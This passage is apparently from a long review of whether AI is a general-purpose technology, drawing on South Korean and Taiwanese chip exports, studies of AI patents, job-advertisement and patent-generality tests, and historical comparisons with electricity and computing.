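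Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at where investment fell. Crowding out should reduce investment in industries that need the same inputs as data centers, and in regions where many data centers were built. High interest rates should reduce investment in industries that borrow heavily, wherever they are. McKinsey's totals are national, so they are consistent with crowding out but don't show how much of it has occurred.

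### Chips in the exports of South Korea and Taiwan

The high price of memory chips is a windfall for South Korea, whose exports show how far an AI boom can concentrate an economy. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record* gives the official figures for November 2026. Exports were 121.6 billion dollars, double the level of a year earlier. Chips made up 51.8 percent of them, and chip exports had grown by 264.9 percent. The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) puts that growth at 259 percent, which makes little difference. The growth rates imply the following figures for November 2025:

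| South Korean exports | November 2025 | November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $17.3 billion (28%) | $63.0 billion (52%) | 265% |
| Computers | $1.4 billion (2%) | $7.1 billion (6%) | 410% |
| Everything else | $42.1 billion (69%) | $51.5 billion (42%) | 22% |

The computer figures come from a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*, which also lists other industries. November exports rose in 17 of Korea's 20 main categories, including ships by 35 percent and steel by 23 percent. Only cars, household goods and health products declined, and car exports fell by just 3 percent. If chipmakers were drawing workers and capital away from the rest of the economy on a large scale, more industries should be shrinking. The November figures also look better than an investment analyst's earlier description of most other Korean exports as weak.

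Prices explain part of the concentration. The contract price of a standard memory chip rose from 45 dollars in July to 51 dollars in November, according to 박, and chipmakers earned more from the same number of chips. A higher price raises the chip share of exports even if no workers leave shipbuilding. If chip prices halved and nothing else changed, chips would drop from 52 to about 35 percent of exports.

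The growth in computer exports is weak evidence for the headline of Korea Pro's *South Korea's AI export boom begins to spread beyond semiconductor makers* (2026), because it comes mainly from storage drives for data centers. These drives consist largely of memory chips, so much of the "spread" is the same product in another customs category. Exports of electrical equipment, up 53 percent, may be better evidence of diversification if the buyers are building data centers. The government isn't relying on such a spread, and the industry minister has promised to develop sources of growth beyond chips.

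The boom also distorts South Korea's RCA, as the new oil field distorted the fish exporter's. Steel exports grew by 23 percent while total exports doubled, so an RCA of 1.5 in steel would have dropped to about 0.92 if steel's share of world exports had stayed the same. A study that relies on RCA could therefore find that the boom made South Korea lose many of its specializations.

Taiwan's exports are similarly concentrated. Chips and other electronic parts, plus servers and other computing equipment, made up well over half of them in 2025. Some Korean memory chips go to Taiwan, where TSMC packages them with processors, so the same chips can be counted in both countries' exports. Most of the final buyers are American companies, and if they cut back, both countries' largest export would fall first.

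### Do countries that invent AI grow faster?

Export figures for the current AI boom cover only a few years, but patent records go back decades. Two studies from 2023 used AI patents to test whether AI helps whole economies, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Gonzales (2023), in *Implications of AI innovation on economic growth*, identified AI patents by searching patent text for AI terms, and compared countries between 1970 and 2019. Countries with more AI patents grew faster, and the link was stronger for AI patents than for patents in general. It was also more robust in advanced economies and in the later part of the period. Because growth could itself lead to more patents, Gonzales used the generalized method of moments, which typically relies on countries' past values to predict present ones.

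Parteka and Kordalska (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and productivity*, used AI patent applications and scientific papers from the mid-1980s onward, in OECD countries and in a wider group. They found that AI played a negligible part in labor productivity growth, and this held when they changed the countries, measures and method. OECD countries with more AI patents per worker tended to have higher productivity (a correlation of 0.33), but not faster productivity growth (about −0.06).

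The studies measure different outcomes, which could explain much of their disagreement. An economy can grow because more people work or people work longer, without output per hour rising. Babina and colleagues likewise found that AI went with higher sales in companies, but not with higher sales per worker. The studies also cover different years and identify AI patents differently. If AI's benefits arrive late, as the J-curve suggests, Parteka and Kordalska's data may end too early to show them, though the same delay should also have weakened Gonzales's result.

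Another possible explanation for Gonzales's larger coefficient for AI patents is that countries with strong universities, modern technology companies and plenty of capital file more of them, and would have grown faster anyway. In OECD countries, AI patents were only 0.18 percent of all patents in 1985 and 1.8 percent in 2016, so it is hard to see how they could matter more for a national economy than all the others. Advanced economies have more of these advantages, which would also explain why the link is more robust there.

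Both studies count AI that a country invents, and Parteka and Kordalska point out that these counts do not measure adoption. A country that makes good use of imported AI may have few AI patents, so their result doesn't show that AI has failed to raise productivity.

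## Tests of whether AI is a general-purpose technology

A country can gain a great deal from imported AI if many industries can build on it. Economists test whether AI is a general-purpose technology by looking for three traits: wide use, continuing improvement, and inventions in the industries that use it. Studies of the 2010s cover machine learning, in which programs find patterns in examples, while newer ones cover generative AI.

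### Evidence from job advertisements

*Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) uses 202 million US job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 to test whether a technology is general-purpose while it is still young. An employer that plans to use a technology has to look for people who know it, so job advertisements reflect interest years before patents do. The candidate technologies came from the "hype cycle", a list of emerging technologies that the consulting firm Gartner publishes. Twenty-one of these also appeared as skills in the advertisements, including machine learning, blockchain and the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

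To measure wide use, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every industry has the same share of the advertisements that ask for a technology, and close to 1 if a single industry has nearly all of them. If four industries have 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, it is 0.45. To measure continuing improvement, they counted the research jobs that ask for the technology and calculated their share of all jobs that ask for it. To measure inventions in other industries, they calculated the Gini coefficient for research jobs only.

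Six data technologies, including machine learning and data science, kept appearing in the same advertisements. Goldfarb and colleagues let machine learning stand for the whole cluster, which left 16 technologies to rank. These are the 2019 results for seven of them:

| | Gini, all jobs | Research jobs | Research share of jobs | Gini, research jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 (5th) | 19,772 (1st) | 13.0% (4th) | 0.60 (1st) |
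| Cloud computing | 0.62 (3rd) | 11,274 (2nd) | 1.9% (13th) | 0.63 (2nd) |
| Robotics | 0.57 (2nd) | 6,405 (3rd) | 6.1% (7th) | 0.64 (3rd) |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 (1st) | 6,354 (4th) | 1.6% (14th) | 0.74 (5th) |
| 3D printing | 0.75 (7th) | 1,569 (8th) | 12.5% (5th) | 0.82 (6th) |
| Blockchain | 0.77 (9th) | 524 (11th) | 3.3% (11th) | 0.89 (9th) |
| CRISPR | 0.95 (15th) | 2,609 (5th) | 71.1% (1st) | 0.90 (11th) |

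Machine learning is the only technology in the top five on every measure, and Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the cluster of technologies it belongs to is relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology.

Machine learning's lead depends on the research share, which is the least convincing of the four measures. CRISPR ranks first on that measure because gene editing is done almost entirely in laboratories. When Goldfarb and colleagues compared their measures with patent data, technologies with a higher research share had fewer patents. On the other three measures, machine learning's ranks add up to 7, the same as cloud computing's, and robotics is just behind with 8.

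The advertisements therefore identify a group of digital technologies more than machine learning alone. Robotics belongs to that group, but only 9 percent of robotics advertisements in 2019 also listed machine learning as a skill. This is another reason not to treat findings about robots as findings about AI in general.

Research jobs are also an imperfect sign that a technology is improving. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that many scientists use microscopes without improving them.

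### Possible use and actual use

Job advertisements show where employers wanted AI skills, but AI could also be useful where no one uses it yet. To estimate where, a 2024 article in *Science* by Eloundou and three colleagues went through the tasks that make up each occupation. It counted a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. About 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19 percent at least half, according to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*.

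The 80 percent figure includes workers for whom AI could speed up only a few tasks. A nurse with 20 tasks would count if AI could speed up two of them, both paperwork. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers' warning that the estimates also depend heavily on their assumptions. Regulation, cost or a shortage of skills may also keep a task unchanged for years, even if AI could speed it up.

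Actual use is lower and varies widely by industry. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of US businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the spring, the share was 39.7 percent in the information sector and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, according to Your AI Reference's *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026). By late 2026, the share for all businesses had reached a quarter, and among computing and publishing firms, a narrower group, it was above 60 percent, Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

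Agriculture, transportation and construction are at the low end of AI use. Manufacturing is in the lower half, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses national Census data. This weakens the case that AI will lead to diversification, since most of the products in export studies come from factories and farms. If AI leads to new exports soon, they are more likely to be software and financial services, which trade data record much less precisely.

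Many companies that use AI don't use it to produce their goods or services. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the last surveys with the old question, about 13 percent of companies with at least 250 employees said yes. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports 40.7 percent for the new question by October 2026, but marks the two series as not comparable. Some of the increase is real growth over a year, and some comes from the broader question, which newly counts firms such as a furniture factory that uses a chatbot only to write its advertisements.

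Counts of AI users also include those who use it only occasionally. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of the firms they surveyed in four rich countries use AI, but executives at these firms use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Among US employees, 53 percent used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. At the end of 2025 the figures were 50 and 13 percent, so daily use is growing slowly.

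Some firms in every sector use AI, so it passes a loose test of wide use, but it doesn't yet pass a strict test that requires most industries to rely on it for their main work.

### Improvement at a given cost

Continuing improvement is the easiest trait to establish, but not every growth figure is evidence of it. According to PPC Land, the computing power that developers use to train AI models grew 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. That shows that developers spent more, which can increase output without improving the technology.

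Baily and colleagues therefore ask how much more AI can do for the same money. Part of the gain comes from hardware. In 2007, a graphics processor, the type of chip that AI runs on, cost 349 dollars and performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second. In 2024, one that cost 299 dollars performed 15.1 trillion. The price of the same amount of computing fell by about 98 percent over that period, or 21 percent a year.

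Better methods have improved AI even faster. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that these methods make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a job that now takes $9 of computing would take $1 in two years if computing prices didn't change. An earlier estimate was that the cost of training a model of a given size halved every eight months through 2024, which is almost the same pace.

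Improvement matters because it makes a technology worth using in more places. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the light bulb. Good lighting made workplaces more productive, but the direct gains stopped once nearly every workplace had it. By contrast, AI that keeps getting cheaper can keep spreading, and industries that already use it may find another use for it.

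### Inventions in other industries

The test for inventions in other industries usually relies on patents. A patent's generality score measures how widely later inventors build on it, using the fields of the later patents that cite it:

generality = 1 − sum of (each field's share of the citations)²

Suppose ten later patents cite an AI patent: five in computing, three in medicine and two in transport. The score is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62. If all ten were in computing, the score would be 0.

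A patent with a single citation always scores 0, and Goldfarb and colleagues report that researchers who developed such measures warn that citations are not very informative until about a decade has passed. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so researchers can't properly score the patents that followed it until the 2030s.

In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, an OECD study, Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) used simpler measures, which give earlier results. They counted generative AI patents in more than 21 areas between 2000 and 2023. Software had 32,780, compared with 5,994 in life and medical sciences, 5,473 in business solutions, and 1,420 in banking and finance. More than 80 percent of the generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 received a citation within three years. Later patents in 34 fields, including medical technology and logistics, cited generative AI patents published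 in 2018.

The count of 34 fields doesn't show how much each field builds on AI, because one citation is enough to add a field. Suppose a group of patents receives 1,000 citations, 967 of them in computing and one in each of 33 other fields. The group has reached 34 fields, but its generality score as a group is only 0.06. The count could be the same if medicine and logistics built heavily on AI.

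Calvino and colleagues also looked for the loop between producers and users that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe. They looked for chains in which a patent outside generative AI cites a generative AI patent and is then cited by a later generative AI patent. These chains became more common between 2010 and 2022. This is the closest the patent evidence comes to innovational complementarity, but the number of generative AI patents also rose, which would produce more chains anyway.

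The result could also depend on which patents count as AI. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways of identifying AI patents among US patents from 1990 to 2019. One searches for recent AI keywords, another looks for citations of AI research, and two come from patent authorities. The four sets range from 54,000 to 595,000 patents. Together they contain 732,000 patents, but only about 10,000 (1.37 percent) are in all four.

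Even so, all four sets show the traits of a general-purpose technology, most clearly the small keyword set. This may be because AI is so general that how it is defined hardly matters. It may also be because any large set of digital patents would pass the tests, in which case passing would be little evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology. Running the same tests on software patents unrelated to AI would help to decide between these explanations.

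Patenting has sped up since those studies. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, reports that 37,808 generative AI inventions were published in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Some come from industries that use AI. State Grid, China's giant electricity utility, holds 1,144 generative AI inventions, most of them from the last two years. But about 8 percent of the 2025 total came from SoftBank, a Japanese company that had almost none before, so a surge in patents can partly reflect one company's legal strategy.

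Baily and colleagues list products instead of patents. Their examples include ChatGPT, coding assistants, AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, and an Nvidia toolkit for putting AI into robots. AI companies and their suppliers made most of these, so they are weak evidence of inventions by users. A few are better evidence, such as software that helps control-room operators balance supply and demand on a power grid, but that software improves a power company's existing business. None of the examples involves a company entering a new industry because of AI.

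### AI as a research tool

Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI, like the deep learning that Cockburn and colleagues studied, is an invention in the method of invention. They give examples from four parts of research. AI can repair blurred images, analyze large collections of text, replace some experiments with simulations of a patient or a factory, and draft papers and grant applications.

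Some of their evidence is thin. They report that the number of AI patents in the United States has been about 50 percent higher since 2019, but this measures the invention of AI rather than its use in inventing other things. They also count companies that mention AI within ten words of "research" or "discover" when talking to investors, and find about 60 each quarter since 2023. This count would include companies that do research on AI as well as those that use AI to develop other products, such as paint. Records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude are more useful because they show that scientists use it far more than their share of the workforce would suggest, though they don't show whether scientists discover more as a result.

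AI's results in mathematics are much stronger evidence. Carollo and colleagues point to the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, compared with four in the best earlier year. AI has also found a faster way to multiply very large tables of numbers, an operation central to much scientific computing. Baily and colleagues had left open whether generative AI can grasp underlying structure or only applies rules of thumb. The second view is now hard to defend, at least in mathematics.

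Mathematics is also the most favorable case, because a proof needs no laboratory, clinical trial or factory, and a computer can often check it. A published proof is available to everyone, so engineers in Vietnam can use a faster algorithm as soon as engineers in California can.

### Can the tests tell technologies apart?

Critics object that too many things qualify as general-purpose technologies. A list that Baily and colleagues adapt from the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar has 16 entries, including writing, the three-masted sailing ship and lean production, a way of organizing factories. Others have proposed 3D printing, nanotechnology and blockchain. The economic historian Alexander Field asked in the title of a 2008 paper whether economic history needs the concept.

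The usual reply is that claims that a technology is general-purpose rest mostly on wide interest in it, and that few technologies have all three traits. Goldfarb and colleagues' ranking partly supports this, since blockchain and nanotechnology rank low. Hötte and colleagues give nuclear power as an example of an important technology with too few uses to qualify. But a ranking doesn't set a threshold for qualifying, and some technology would come first even if none qualified. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that they can say only which technologies are more likely to qualify than others.

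It is also unclear whether AI is one technology. Hötte and colleagues discuss the view that it is a bundle of several, including data, chips and prediction software. The bundle could be general-purpose even if some parts aren't, so a country that invests in one part, such as data centers, may not have invested in a general-purpose technology.

A bigger problem is that these tests rely on hindsight. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar could classify the steam engine because they knew its full history. In 2010, employers posted only 7,255 machine-learning jobs, and the Gini coefficient for machine-learning research jobs was 0.86, compared with 0.60 in 2019. If Goldfarb and colleagues had done their study in 2010, machine learning would have looked like a specialty.

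All four job measures helped to predict how many patents a technology would have five years later, even after controlling for its past patents. Only one, the spread of research jobs across industries, clearly helped to predict how many different classes those patents would cover, which is the outcome closer to generality. An early test based on jobs is therefore better than a guess, but it is weakest at predicting generality, the trait that matters most for diversification.

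### Bresnahan's doubts

Timothy Bresnahan, who helped create the concept of a general-purpose technology, doubts that AI qualifies yet. As Baily and colleagues report his argument, the early users of machine learning were mostly companies that had been digital from the start, such as Amazon, which used it to forecast demand, and Google, which used it to rank search results. They could replace one program with a better one. A company that runs its warehouses with paper forms has to reorganize before AI is useful to it, and the theory depends on this kind of complementary invention. As late as spring 2018, Bresnahan saw little use of AI beyond the internet giants.

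His argument has held up better than his observation about 2018, which is out of date. AI has spread well beyond the internet giants, and small companies can rent it through cloud services instead of building their own. But computing and publishing firms, which have the least to reorganize, still use it at the highest rates. Baily and colleagues agree that it is unclear whether other companies will make the changes that would make generative AI a true general-purpose technology.

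If Bresnahan is right, researchers should look for evidence in established companies in older industries rather than count total users. A shipyard that redesigned its assembly around AI and then started to sell offshore wind platforms would be stronger evidence than a thousand firms with chatbot subscriptions.

### A general technology doesn't favor the country that pays for it

Even if AI passes every test, that would not show that a country that invests in it is more likely to diversify. A technology can be widely used, improve quickly and lead to inventions everywhere without doing much for the country where it began.

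The generality score doesn't measure whether the inventing country has diversified. Suppose the AI patent with ten citations and a score of 0.62 is Canadian, as are the five computing patents that cite it, while the three medical ones are German and the two transport ones are Japanese. The invention is general, but Canada has entered no field outside computing. If all ten citing patents were Canadian, Canada would have entered medicine and transport too, and the score would still be 0.62.

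The generality of a technology may even weaken the link between investing in it and gaining from it. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research showing that inventors struggle to keep most of the value of a technology that suits many industries. The profits often go to companies that own the assets needed to make the technology useful, such as factories, sales networks or medical records, and those companies may be in other countries.

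Counts of inventions don't settle the matter either. Inventors in China published about three-quarters of the world's new generative AI inventions in 2024 and 2025, according to WIPO. Only about 9 percent of generative AI inventions worldwide in 2025 had patents published in more than one jurisdiction, partly because Chinese applicants mostly file at home. Different countries lead in inventing AI, investing in it and using it, and calling AI a general-purpose technology gives no reason to expect one of them to develop new exports before the others.

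Researchers could adapt the patent test to countries. For each country's AI patents, they could calculate generality twice, once with all citing patents and once with only domestic ones. If the domestic score were nearly as high, the country's own industries would be building on its AI across many fields. Researchers could then check whether countries with high domestic scores later exported more new products than countries whose AI inventions were mostly used abroad.

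## Earlier general-purpose technologies

Steam, electricity and computing have already gone through much of the development that economists are trying to forecast for AI. Their histories show how long factories took to benefit from a new technology, and whether the countries that produced it gained more than those that used it. But economic historians have mostly measured productivity, wages and jobs, so there is little evidence on new exports, even for century-old technologies.

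### Forty years from power station to productivity

New York and London had power stations by the early 1880s. In 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, which summarizes a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that people could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David pointed out that the same had once been true of electricity.

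The horsepower figures that Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, give for US factories show how slow the start was:

| US factories | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of all horsepower | 5% | 25% | 55% | 82% |
| Share of motor power that ran on purchased electricity | 37% | 36% | 57% | 64% |

Factory owners with working steam engines had little reason to scrap them. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes how many owners instead added a few large electric motors, each turning a section of the old overhead shafts to drive a group of machines. This "group drive" left the building and the order of work largely unchanged. The larger gains came from rearranging the machines, which required a separate motor for each one ("unit drive") and mostly had to wait for the new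 factories of the 1920s. Without heavy shafts hanging from the ceiling, builders could also put up light, single-story plants, and workers could alter one department without stopping the others.

US manufacturing productivity (output relative to labor and capital together) grew by 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if the cause was a technology that nearly all of them used.

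Other things changed along with electricity, though. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave companies good reason to reorganize, whatever powered their machines. David and Wright credit the combination of electricity, more expensive labor and favorable conditions for investment.

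Part of such a delay can come from measurement, as in the productivity J-curve, but most factories had not yet been rebuilt. Mishra and colleagues had 11 years of data on AI investment. A similar study of electricity starting in 1882, when New York's first large power station opened, would have ended in 1892, when electricity supplied less than 1 percent of the power in a typical industry. A researcher who found no effect by then would have learned nothing about what electricity did later, and if they had found a link to new products, electricity could hardly have been the cause.

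### How electricity and computing spread

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compare electricity and computing in the United States. They date each technology from the year it reached a 1 percent share in the median industry, 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computing. Electricity's spread leveled off after about 35 years, when nearly 70 percent of households had it. Computing was still spreading in 2003.

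Electricity spread fairly evenly across manufacturing industries, and most of the heaviest users in 1899 were still among the heaviest in 1929. Computing spread less evenly. By 1975, computer equipment and software made up more than 5 percent of the capital in six of 62 industries, while some others hardly invested in them until after 1985.

Computing improved far more than electricity, however. Relative to other prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in the four decades after 1960. Patents and trademarks per person surged in both periods, but much more during the computing era. Computing therefore seems to be better at spurring invention, the trait that matters most for diversification, though these counts include inventions that had nothing to do with computers.

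Jovanovic and Rousseau also checked whether new companies appeared where the technology was used most. Across 15 manufacturing industries, those that used more electricity had slightly more of their stock-market value in newly listed companies, but electricity explained only about 3 percent of the differences between industries. The result for computers was also positive and not statistically significant. Many new companies listed during both periods, but not clearly more of them in the industries that had adopted the most.

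### Patent tests on technologies with a known outcome

Patent tests like those for AI are easier to judge on a technology whose history is known. Electricity failed one of them. *Was electricity a general purpose technology?* (Moser and Nicholas, 2004) traced patent citations made between 1976 and 2002 to a sample of US patents from the 1920s. The electrical patents were broader in scope and more original than the others when they were granted, but later patents cited them less often, from a narrower range of industries and over a shorter period. Moser and Nicholas concluded that chemistry had at least as good a claim to being a general-purpose technology, and that scientific advances in general caused the productivity surge of the 1920s.

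*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (Kander, Enflo and Schön, 2007) replies that inventors stop citing an idea once it is common knowledge. A company that patents a lamp today doesn't cite the lamp patents of the 1880s, so the most general technologies may score worst on citation-based measures. The patent classification also hides some uses of electricity. Only two of the ten most general patents in the sample were classified as electrical, but two more used electricity as a power source.

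Kander and colleagues prefer to look for effects on production. In the Swedish machinery and chemical industries between 1936 and 1987, electricity use and output per unit of energy followed a common long-run trend. This held even when they counted the energy lost in generating each industry's electricity as part of its energy use. The result supports the view that electricity raises productivity, but it doesn't show whether Sweden began making new products.

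Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, avoids citations by searching the text of patents and the classes that examiners gave them. On these measures electricity passes:

- **Improvement.** Electrical inventions grew from 1 percent of US patents in 1850 to almost 10 percent in 1930.
- **Wide use.** Electrical terms appeared in under 5 percent of the other patent classes in 1850 and in more than 80 percent by the end of the 1930s.
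- **Inventions elsewhere.** By the early 1920s, patents combined electrical technology with more outside classes than they did mechanical or chemical technology.

The method matters because a citation test can miss technologies that a patent's text describes. For example, a 1960 patent for a tape recorder describes electrical components but cites only communications and mechanical patents.

These measures also have a weakness, since a few patents that mention a circuit can put a whole class on the list. Petralia also chose them believing that electricity should pass, arguing that if a test can't recognize electricity, either patents are the wrong evidence or the criteria are impossible to meet. That is reasonable, but it makes electricity's pass weak evidence that it was a general-purpose technology. Computing has done well on citations too. In *Uncovering GPTS with Patent Data*, Hall and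 Trajtenberg (2004) ranked three million US patents, and most of the top ones were in information and communication technology. Their study was also retrospective, covering patents from 1967 to 1999.

A harder test would be to check whether early scores predict which technologies later spread. *GPT Indicators* (Petralia 2020) provides yearly scores since 1920 for every class of US patents, so researchers could take the classes that scored highest in 1930 or 1970 and count how many later faded.

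### What happened to the places that adopted them

Comparisons between US counties come closer to the question of diversification. In *GPTs and growth*, Petralia (2021) cites earlier research which found that counties that adopted the Corliss engine, an improved steam engine, gained population faster in the late nineteenth century. Petralia's own analysis found that places with electrical patents grew faster and had higher wages than others between 1920 and 1930, but this may be because electrical inventors moved to places that were already doing well.

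*Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* addresses this problem using each county's hydroelectric potential, which affected where companies built power lines. The average expansion of high-voltage lines between 1910 and 1940 raised the share of operatives (mostly machine workers) in a county's workforce by 3.3 percentage points and lowered the share of farmers by 2.1 points. A farming county that gains factories has diversified, so this is rare causal evidence for the idea. The evidence isn't perfect, because fast rivers had attracted mills long before 1910, and job titles don't show whether a county's new factories made goods that the rest of the country didn't already make. The counties also gained from using electricity without needing to build generators.

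Lo and Sutthiphisal, in *Crossover Inventions and Knowledge Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, studied where Americans in the late nineteenth century invented ways to use electricity in other industries. Knowledge passing between industries and experience using the technology had little influence on where people made these inventions. If AI is similar, a country can't count on nearby AI companies to make its shipyards or hospitals more inventive.

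### Producing the technology or spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries pulled ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, and that this took a large supply of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. He argues against the leading-sector view, in which a country pulls ahead by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting the profits before its rivals catch up.

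Ding has three main cases. He attributes Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution to mechanics who used iron machinery in many trades, not to cotton alone. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, which he attributes to American companies adopting computers across more of the economy.

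Japan is a good test because it led in production in one era and in use in another. Japanese companies made about half of the world's chips in the late 1980s but later lost most of that lead. The computing case doesn't cleanly separate use from production, though, because the United States also led in processors and software.

Electricity gives a cleaner comparison. Japan electrified its factories entirely with borrowed technology, and by 1930 it had gone further than the United States, according to the research that David and Wright draw on. Their figures for manufacturing productivity are:

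| Growth per year | Before | During the surge |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–1919) | 5.3% (1919–1929) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–1920) | 4.3% (1920–1930) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–1937) |

Japan's gain supports Ding, though older estimates show Japanese productivity growing more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after. Britain is harder for him to explain by diffusion alone. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones, but its productivity grew much less. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared Britain and the United States with France, Germany and Japan and found that electric power gave no general boost and that gains varied widely between countries and industries. David and Wright suggest that schooling was one difference, because American high schools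 supplied workers whom employers could easily train for the new factories. This fits Ding's emphasis on skills.

By the end of the 1920s, electricity had made Japan better at producing what it already sold. Small workshops that couldn't afford a steam engine could afford an electric motor, so hand weavers switched to power looms. Small match factories fought off a Swedish competitor by using German-designed machines that ran on small motors. Japan already had both trades, and silk and cotton goods still made up most of its exports at the end of the decade.

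Computing would allow a better test than AI. Customs records show which countries exported computers and which only imported them, and they cover eight separate five-year periods between 1980 and 2020, compared with two for AI. Researchers could count the new products that each group went on to export, but much of the published work measures the volume of trade instead. Freund and Weinhold (2004), in *The Effect of the Internet on International Trade*, found that when the number of web hosts in a country grew 10 percentage points faster, its exports grew about 0.2 points faster. That could come entirely from selling more of the same goods. Zhang and Deng's study of robots in Chinese factories, which found a fall in exports outside high-tech industries, also measured the value of exports.

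### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI has spread faster than electricity did. A quarter of US businesses use it four years after ChatGPT came out, while electric motors supplied 5 percent of factory power 17 years after New York's first large power station opened. But the AI figure counts every business that uses AI at all, while the electricity figure measures the share of work electricity did. Measured by the share of work it does, AI may be closer to where electricity was in 1899 than the adoption figures suggest. The delay could still be shorter for AI than for electricity, at least in software and finance, where a company can change how it works without putting up a new building.

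A bigger difference is that AI crosses borders easily. Early power stations served customers nearby, so a country that wanted electric factories had to invest in generators and lines at home. A country can use AI without building it, because a company in Kenya can rent a model that runs in Virginia. Findings about power lines are therefore better evidence about the effects of adopting AI than about the effects of building it. But a foreign supplier can raise the price of a rented AI service or withdraw it, whereas Japan's match factories kept the machines they had bought.

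The choice of precedents also favors AI. Steam, electricity and computing are on the list because they succeeded, and even a long list leaves out the technologies that disappointed. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, recalls the promises of "power too cheap to meter" at the start of the atomic age. He expected computers to prove worthwhile eventually, but warned that countries can spend heavily on technologies that fail. Suppose five technologies look equally promising and two of them transform the economy. A historian who studies only those two will find that early investment was wise, but a government that had backed one of the five at random would have had a three-in-five chance of being wrong.
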